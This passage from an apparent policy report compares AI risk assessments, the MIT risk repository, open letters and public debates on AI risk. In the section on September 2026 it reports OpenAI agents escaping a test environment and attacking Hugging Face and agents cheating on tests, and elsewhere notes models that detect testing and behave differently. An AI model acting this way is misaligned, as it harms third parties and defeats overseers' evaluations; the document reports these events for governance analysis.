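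The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it does this for published research. For example, it reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, whereas Danish data show almost no effect. The panel's own members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and presumably disagreed on some points. But they describe their text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and they attribute no dissent to anyone.

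The General Assembly also asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, but the members did not fully keep to this. They call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and describe a UN-based platform as a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk. Both ideas may be sensible, but they are recommendations, and the second would give a larger role to the UN, which convened the panel.

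### Why the two lists differ

| | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Assignment | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Authors | The chair and more than 30 writers | 40 appointed members |
| Outside review | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation after publication |
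| Biological and chemical weapons | A section of their own | An entry among the evidence gaps |
| Bias, privacy and environment | In the 2025 edition, not in 2026 | Covered |
| Children | No section of their own | Part of one domain, with a separate brief planned |

Both lists cover cyberattacks, manipulation, lost jobs and loss of control. The broader list still includes catastrophic risks. The UN panel puts loss of control first in its discussion of AI agents (systems that act towards goals with little supervision), and it warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management keeps lagging behind.

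Mandates explain some of the differences. The General Assembly's resolution restricts the panel to non-military matters, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The panel discusses misuse by private groups, but mainly to say that researchers do not understand how large the danger is. Bengio and colleagues faced much the same uncertainty but gave the subject a section, because uncertainty was their reason for choosing a risk.

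Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope partly to complement the UN panel. When they published the safety report in February 2026, the General Assembly was only just appointing the panel's members, who first met in March. The panel has since taken up most of the subjects the safety report dropped, but it mentions copyright only in passing, so neither report has much on the use of artists' work in training datasets.

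A panel's membership also affects which risks it discusses. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, whereas almost all the safety report's writers work at North American or European institutions. The UN report has much more than the safety report on languages that AI handles badly. In one of its examples, translation software rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in a message to speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, about what they had received intravenously. One of the UN report's main sources on languages is a 2026 paper co-written by a panel member, Anna Korhonen. The report's explanation of why chatbots write fluently but inaccurately comes from an article by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. Sonia Livingstone, who has long studied children's lives online, is also a member, and one of the report's domains has child safety in its name.

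Experts are appointed for their research, so it is unsurprising that a panel cites its own members. The choice of members therefore partly determines which risks the panel lists. A panel with a copyright scholar on it would probably have said more about copyright.

### One scientist at the head of both

Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Schölkopf and the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report.

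Mila presents its founder's role as part of its commitment to scientific rigour and to giving independent research a decisive place in AI governance. A practical defence is that someone who knows what one report covers can keep the other from duplicating it, and that few scientists have comparable experience of running an assessment this large. Bengio also has less control at the UN, where the panel's 40 members are all authors and elected him and Ressa jointly.

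The argument against this arrangement is that governments may believe they have two independent opinions when the two are only partly independent. The UN panel repeatedly cites the safety report, including for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When a warning appears in both reports, the UN panel may only be repeating the safety report. Bengio has also taken a side in the dispute, arguing at the 2023 Munk Debate that AI poses an existential threat. He may still be right, and a chair with no views on AI risk would probably know little about it. But his involvement makes it more important to know who disagreed with the text and why, and neither report's disclaimer includes that information.

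Public statements can also go further than a consensus text. At the launch, the United Nations quoted Ressa as saying that the risks "to our species" were too high. The report warns of catastrophe but does not mention extinction.

### How MIT built a list of lists

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere collected existing lists of AI risks instead of asking a panel which risks belong on a list. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *The AI risk repository*.

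Their searches and early requests to experts turned up 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, using software that learned which ones were likely to be relevant, until it indicated that the rest were unlikely to be. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The resulting 74 documents consist of 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports.

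The team then copied out every category and subcategory of risk, 1,725 in all. To sort them, they started from existing classification schemes and revised these where entries did not fit. One of the two resulting schemes classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it does so on purpose, and whether the risk arises before or after the system is put into use. The other sorts risks into seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI systems, and 24 subdomains. The team could place 1,506 of the entries, or 87 percent, in the second scheme.

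The collection helps clear up confusion over terms. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data in one document and to freedom from government surveillance in another. The collection also shows how much any one list omits. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the first version contained just over 700 risks from 43 documents, and that even the most thorough document missed about 30 percent of them.

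Some of the 1,725 risks overlap, however. If one document lists "privacy risks" and another lists leaks of sensitive information, the total includes both, and it also counts a category separately from its own subcategories. The total is therefore a better measure of how much people have written about AI risks than of how many different dangers exist.

Experts recommended 40 of the repository's 74 documents, including nine of the first 43 and all 31 added later. Risto Uuk, one of the repository's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, and Stephen Casper, another author, also helped write the safety report. The repository's list is broader than either panel's, but people from the same circles helped produce it.

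### Why counting mentions does not rank risks

Some subdomains appear in very few of the documents. AI welfare, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appears in about two of the 74 (3 percent). Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in about five (7 percent).

Multi-agent risks may be important despite the low figures. The UN panel treats conflict, collusion and failed coordination among AI agents as a new kind of systemic risk that testing a single agent cannot detect. Few older documents mention these risks because few such agents existed at the time. Slattery and colleagues read the low figures as a sign that future lists may need to widen their coverage.

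Frequency can also mislead when authors borrow categories from an earlier list, which adds to the count without adding evidence. If one document divides discrimination into ten subcategories and another covers pandemics in a single line, discrimination gets ten times as many entries. Counting documents instead of entries solves this second problem, but not the borrowing.

The repository's inclusion rules also distort its counts. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, which makes sense in a project that compares classifications. But under this rule, a hundred detailed studies of AI and biological weapons would add nothing to the count for weapons, while a brief mention in a general list would add one. As a result, a risk serious enough to have its own literature could look neglected.

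Finding out which risks matter most requires asking directly about likelihood and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about both, and they ranked dangerous capabilities first for severity, followed by competition among developers or states. The experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains, none of which is about children. Sexual images of children come under toxic content, a child's attachment to a chatbot would come under overreliance, and a leak of school records would come under privacy. The ranking therefore could not have shown harm to children as the gravest problem, even if every expert had thought it was.

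### Acting too early or waiting too long

A government with a complete and fairly ranked list of risks would still have to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this decision an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly.

Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 20 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion would prevent 80 percent of any damage if the government acts now. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $1.6 billion, so the expected net benefit of acting now is $0.6 billion.

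The government could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is. If the safeguard would by then prevent only 30 percent of the damage, the expected net benefit of waiting is 0.2 × ($3 billion − $1 billion) = $0.4 billion, so acting now is better. If a late safeguard would still prevent 60 percent, the expected net benefit is 0.2 × ($6 billion − $1 billion) = $1 billion, so waiting is better. The government has the same evidence about the danger in both cases, and the better choice changes only because a late safeguard prevents more of the damage in the second.

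People who agree about the facts of AI risk can still disagree about when to act. Those who worry about permanently losing control of AI systems will assume that acting late achieves almost nothing, while those who worry about clumsy regulation will expect early safeguards to fail or to cost more than their supporters admit.

Bengio and colleagues describe both sides of the dilemma, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only one in its executive summary, that the evidence may come too late. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the cost of waiting was rising. A minister who reads only the UN's version will see an argument for acting soon and may not realise that acting early also has risks.

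Events since the safety report's deadline suggest that waiting can be harmful. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, and wrote that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cybersecurity. In April 2026, two months after the report came out, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The UN panel reports that the best models now succeed at 83.1 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of whether AI can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, up from 22.6 percent a year earlier. But developers also used this ability to repair flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, so it is still unclear who gains more.

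Governments can ease the dilemma by getting evidence sooner. They now mostly see the test results developers choose to share, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. The UN panel suggests tests in realistic settings, deeper access for trusted outside evaluators and systematic reporting of incidents after release.

Another option is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger action. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will add specified safeguards or hold the model back. The developer can then avoid adding safeguards against a danger that never appears, and has already decided how to respond if it does. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But the UN panel notes that leading developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard test and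 no outside check on whether a model has crossed one.

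## Open letters and public statements

Signing an open letter takes much less work than serving on a scientific panel. Signatories don't have to review evidence or write a chapter, and a professor can read the whole text and sign it in five minutes. Policymakers and journalists notice open letters mainly because of who signed them.

Organisers usually start by writing a short draft and privately seeking well-known signatories, who help to attract others. They then publish the text and names together, with material for the press. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release for a statement on AI and the economy, mentions sixteen Nobel laureates in its headline and includes quotations from the four organisers and two of the laureates. Opponents may publish a reply. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in the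 summer of 2026 about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and published its own position three days later.

Press coverage can change what a statement seems to mean. In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. ABC7 Los Angeles covered it under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and Landemore and Tang also describe it as a call for an international slowdown. However, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. A harmless slip appears in *'We are driving in the fog'*, where Lichtenberg (2026)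 credits the remark in his title to the economist Anton Korinek, while the Stanford release credits it to Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR.

### What a demand costs

Each claim added to a text gives somebody a reason not to sign. If organisers approached 1,000 people and 80 percent of them would accept any given claim, a text with one claim could get 800 signatures. A text with five could get about 328 (1,000 × 0.8⁵) if people judged each claim independently. In practice, people who accept one claim are usually more likely to accept the others, so the drop would be smaller.

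The two best-known statements of 2023 suggest that making a demand affects who signs a statement as well as how many people do. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By 29 March, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not.

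All three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that May. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes its single 22-word sentence, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions no other risk from AI and contains no specific request, so a company head could sign it and still train larger models.

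In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. So the demand for a pause may have put him off because he thought it was wrong, and not only because it would have cost his company money.

The pause letter cited work by the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in support, but within days they objected to its choice of risks. They said it focused on imagined future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems.

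A letter can cover both lists of risks if it asks for something both camps want. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, names risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. It asks companies not to use agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risk, and to support "a culture of open criticism", as The Hill reported. But signing meant publicly criticising a present or former employer, and only 13 people signed in June 2024, some of them anonymously.

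### The statements compared

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute demanded much more than a six-month pause. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported more than 1,000 signatories on 22 October. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement still attracted a broad coalition, perhaps because few of the famous signatories would have had to carry out the ban. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

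The institute released a poll at the same time. Nolan reports that 64 percent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

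| Statement | Organiser | Signatories, with date of count | Risk named | Action asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | More than 1,000 (29 March 2023) | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | A pause of at least six months in training the strongest models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds (2023) | Extinction | None beyond making the risk a priority |
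| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Current and former employees of AI companies | 13 (June 2024) | From inequality to extinction | Freedom for staff to criticise |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | More than 1,000 (22 October 2025) | Lost jobs and liberties, disempowerment, threats to national security | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
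| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Four economists | More than 200, with 16 Nobel laureates (13 July 2026) | Large-scale job displacement | Research, incentives, guardrails and institutions |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,134 (28 July 2026) | AI progress that outruns understanding and control | US support for developing tools to pace AI research |

Counts of signatories for *Pacing the Frontier* differ because people kept signing. Stan (2026) gives 1,134 for the day of publication. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and by 2 August Willison was quoting 1,324. For the economists' statement, Stanford counted 16 Nobel laureates on the day of release, and a later essay by Landemore counted 17.

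### What people mean when they sign

People who sign an open letter endorse the whole text, so their signatures do not show which part mattered to them. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at MIT, interviewed early signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few were worried about an imminent threat to humanity, and many did not expect a six-month pause to happen. Press coverage at the time had treated the letter mainly as a warning of doom.

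Nobody seems to have done the same for *Pacing the Frontier*, but some of its signatories left public comments. On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the comments and the signature list as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one made in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

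All four could sign because the text calls for the ability to slow down without specifying when anyone should use it. The main argument for such wording is that governments can develop tools before they agree on whether they need them. However, it also means that the 1,134 signatures can't be counted as support for slowing AI down. The comments come from 70 people, or 6 percent of those who had signed, and are probably unrepresentative.

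One company was heavily represented among the "employees of frontier AI companies" who signed. Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the 1,134 signatures, or 47 percent, compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The companies differ in size, and these figures do not show what share of each workforce signed. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous, so readers could not judge their expertise.

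Signatories sometimes cared about risks missing from the statement itself, which is the part officials are most likely to read. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta began his comment with present-day discrimination and privacy violations, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned labour markets and the environment.

### Objections to "We Must Act Now"

The economists' statement is four sentences long, and much of the criticism concerns what it omits. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society".

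Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, agrees with the warning but objects that the text treats society only as a beneficiary and gives ordinary people no part in deciding what AI is for. She proposes a global public consultation instead. One could reply that policymakers already represent the public, at least in democracies, and that a call for research need not settle who makes every later decision. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Bengio, who signed the text, added separately that the choices should be collective and democratic. But his comment is not part of the text, so people who read only its four sentences would have missed it.

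Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but called it too weak. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), he said that it gives governments no principle to follow, and that companies should design AI to augment workers rather than replace them. The statement has a similar phrase about complementing humans, but it contains no rule that would make a company choose one design over the other.

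Some of the signatories who made the statement newsworthy might not have signed a firmer text. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who has long doubted forecasts of large productivity gains, told Guggenheim that AI could definitely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, but thought it unrealistic to expect it to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level work within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Amodei. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, signed the same statement. The word "may" in its opening sentence allows for both forecasts, which a specific number probably would not have done.

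Görgen, who advises Brazil's ministry of development and industry, complains that most signatories work at American and European institutions. The Stanford release says they come from organisations around the world. Both can be true, and the signatories' locations don't make the warning less accurate. But Görgen also shows how the choice of signatories may affect the choice of risks. The statement refers to "our economy", as if gains and losses would be spread evenly, whereas one organised from Brasília or Manila might have opened with their uneven distribution. Görgen expects the heaviest losses in countries that export the services AI agents are learning to perform, and argues that the profits will go to a few companies in two countries.

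He also notes that executives from the companies building frontier AI signed a call for guardrails that gives no one any obligations, including them. They may have signed because they have inside knowledge of the danger or because they want to hand the problem to governments, and the text doesn't indicate which.

### September 2026

Concern about AI had grown over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 29 July, the day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. On 3 September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative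 Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon was 27 and, The Ringer reports, had spent four months at Anthropic after three years at OpenAI. In July, he had been one of more than a thousand people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

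Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Ringer complained that the media repeated this number as if it carried scientific weight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

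In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the start of the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this at once. He also called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult, and for an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He could be much more specific than in the statement he had signed in July because he needed nobody else's signature.

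Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly agreed with him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not join them and has described the risks as overblown.

President Donald Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". On 15 September, Johnson argued that a moratorium would give up America's edge over China.

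Trump and some critics of the AI industry both doubted the company heads' judgement, for opposite reasons. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help a leader keep its position. Outside evaluators could partly answer that suspicion by reporting whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. Landemore and Tang doubt this is enough while companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves.

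### What the statements changed

*Pacing the Frontier* has had its clearest influence on vocabulary. Amodei took his title from it and linked to it, and Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier". "Pacing" sounds less drastic than "pausing", and Amodei specified that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. The term may have made public agreement easier because it lets company heads support restraint without promising to stop.

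It is harder to show that the statement changed anybody's mind. Amodei and Coxon both signed it, so they presumably held similar views before it appeared. Altman was discussing a slowdown in July. Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack could have prompted the statement, the resignation and the essay without any of them causing the next.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, suggested a different effect. He commented that he signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. An employee who privately favours a slowdown can learn from the list of signatories that people at rival companies may be open to one too, and that they know the same about him. The statement could have this effect without persuading anyone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI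 and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, which fits Schulman's idea. But senior executives at both companies signed it, and the companies might have taken the same position anyway.

Coxon's posts are more likely to have affected politics quickly, since Sanders endorsed his concerns and announced the planned legislation the next day. But Sanders had called for AI regulation before, and Coxon's warning might have reached far fewer people if the July attack had not made it more believable.

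The statements did not persuade the White House or Speaker Johnson. Johnson spent much of his response rejecting a moratorium. Sanders had promised to propose one, but neither *Pacing the Frontier* nor Amodei had asked for it. Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). The July signatories had asked for government help because they believed competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

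## Staged debates and expert surveys

Open letters are signed only by people who agree with them, so the public mostly has to rely on staged debates and surveys to see experts disagree. Debate votes and survey results both measure opinion rather than the risk itself. An audience vote after a debate shows how well the speakers persuaded the people in the room. In a survey, many experts answer the same questions separately, so the result shows what those who replied believe.

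### The Munk Debate on AI

On 22 June 2023, Munk Debates, a Toronto series, sold out the city's Roy Thomson Hall for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued in favour, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter three months earlier, and Bengio had signed it. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mitchell studies analogy and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so both sides included people who understood the technology.

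Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The closing vote failed on the night, so the organisers completed it by email. Support for the motion fell by three points in some accounts and by four in Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*. LeCun and Mitchell won because the series scores debates by the change in the vote, but almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

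### What a three-point swing can hide

Imagine an audience of 1,000 in which 670 people support the motion at the start and 640 at the end. The opposing side has gained 30 votes:

net gain = (supporters who became opponents) − (opponents who became supporters)

The published result would be the same whether 30 supporters changed their minds and nobody else did, or 690 people changed their minds, with 360 supporters becoming opponents and all 330 opponents becoming supporters. The result therefore can't show whether the 92 percent were as open to persuasion as they had said.

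Scoring by movement also favours the side that starts behind. Suppose each person has an 8.8 percent chance of switching, regardless of their side or the quality of the speeches. About 59 of the 670 supporters would become opponents and about 29 of the 330 opponents would become supporters, which gives the opposing side its 30-vote gain. Careless voting could therefore produce the same swing as a slightly better argument.

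In an email vote, the result could also shift without anyone changing their mind, because opponents might be a little more likely to vote. If only 384 of the 670 supporters (57 percent) and 216 of the 330 opponents (65 percent) voted, the result would again be 64 to 36.

Organisers can solve the first problem by matching each person's answers before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

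The audience twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Ten people are too few to establish that experts react differently, but if a format mainly shifts newcomers' estimates, its results will depend on who is in the audience.

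The study has limits. Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk, no other speaker argued against him, and about half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched results. Some listeners may also have felt they should give a higher number after hearing him. But Kestin and Soares could report how many people moved in each direction, which was not possible with the Munk vote.

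### Four speakers and several motions

The speakers in Toronto spent much of their time on questions the motion had not asked.

LeCun argued that AI posed no existential threat because engineers would solve the safety problems. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would solve them. These positions are closer than they sound. A resident may say that fire is no threat to a city with a good fire service, while the fire chief treats it as one every day. The two sides similarly disagreed about whether to count precautions when judging the threat, and the wording of the motion didn't settle this.

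They also argued about dates and about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, partly because of what these models could already do. LeCun accepted a similar range for human-level AI but expected it to come from other methods, including his own. Mitchell doubted LeCun's methods too, and thought AI capable of such a threat would not arrive in the foreseeable future. But the motion specified neither a date nor a technology, so someone who expected dangerous AI in 2100 could have voted for it.

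At other times the speakers moved on to policy. A person can believe that AI threatens humanity and still oppose a ban on large training runs, because the ban might not work or might cost too much. Mitchell also argued, in both her opening and closing statements, that talk of existential risk distracts from misinformation and bias. That argument about priorities depends on the answer to the motion, because few people would consider existential risk a distraction if AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years.

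Each side also conveyed what sort of people hold its view, which may sway an audience more than the arguments do. But the motion's ambiguity was probably the larger problem. "Poses an existential threat" doesn't specify a probability, so two voters who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could vote on opposite sides. A motion such as "AI has at least a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100" would have been duller, but the votes would have been easier to interpret.

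### How a motion selects the risk

On 19 February 2026, the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, debated whether AI should be allowed to make decisions about human life. Its notice, *THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About Human Life*, mentions medical triage and autonomous defence. The debate was therefore about the risk of people deliberately handing life-and-death decisions to AI. One opposing speaker, Fazl Barez, has researched deception in language models. That subject was at the edge of the motion, because a model that deceives its developers makes decisions nobody has allowed it to make.

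The line-up was uneven too. Three invited speakers opposed the motion: a Labour MP with expertise in AI ethics, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, and Barez. The supporting side had one invited academic, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, and two places for students chosen by audition. Even if the students were excellent, a vote after such a debate would have reflected differences between the speakers as well as the strength of the arguments.

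American school debates reach many more people. The National Speech & Debate Association reports more than 100,000 student members, and *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI* (Bauschard, 2026) lists their topics for the 2026–27 season. In September and October, students in one of the main events will debate whether the US government should enact a moratorium on building hyperscale data centres. They will have to learn about electricity demand, water, household bills and local planning. They could also argue that fewer data centres would slow the development of dangerous AI, but the wording of the topic doesn't require them to.

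From January to May, debaters in Texas argued over whether the use of AI in art, music and literature is undesirable on balance. The topic included the use of artists' work as training data, which the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel barely cover. Another national resolution, that technological progress has surpassed humanity's ability to use it ethically, is so broad that students can choose almost any risk to argue about.

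Among those who voted on the school debate topic, about 80 percent of coaches and 68 percent of students picked the data-centre resolution over the alternative. They were choosing a good topic for a competition, and a serious risk may not divide into two sides that teenagers can defend equally well. Students argue both sides in turn, so winning a round doesn't show what they believe. Bauschard, who promotes debate as a way of teaching AI literacy, values it for the practice it gives in argument and judgement, which students get even when the verdict is wrong.

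### Pinker and Alexander choose letters

On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI "anywhere, anytime". Pinker had long doubted that AI would wipe out humanity, and his social media posts frustrated Alexander. Podcasters and debating societies quickly offered to host the debate.

Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called competitive debates "a spectator sport" that reduces a complex issue to two positions, rewards clever put-downs and depends on who buys tickets. He also objected to staking money on an audience vote, arguing that rationalists should bet on checkable predictions. His side had won the only such debate he had taken part in.

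Alexander agreed that debates on stage are bad for finding the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October 2026, he explained that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to Pinker in front of an audience. He then answered Pinker's arguments at length.

They disagreed mainly about intelligence. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his argument depends only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He wrote that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry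 and forecasting, and that nobody has a convincing reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also quoted remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker doubted that the models would improve much.

The quotations count against Pinker as a forecaster of AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence that a more capable AI would kill people, because that also depends on its goals and on what humans could do to stop it. Readers of the letters have time to look up the quotations and notice this gap, but a theatre audience has only a few seconds before the next speaker begins.

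The exchange was heated and long even in writing. Alexander devoted part of his letter to "directly impugning your honor". Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November with an estimated reading time of 52 minutes. It opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

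Robbins (2026) awards points to both Alexander and Pinker in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, and finds that they agree on most of the policy: AI is dangerous, and governments should regulate it but not ban it. If that is right, a vote on whether AI is an existential threat would have split an audience over the nature of AI and hidden the agreement most useful to a legislator.

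### Which researchers answer surveys

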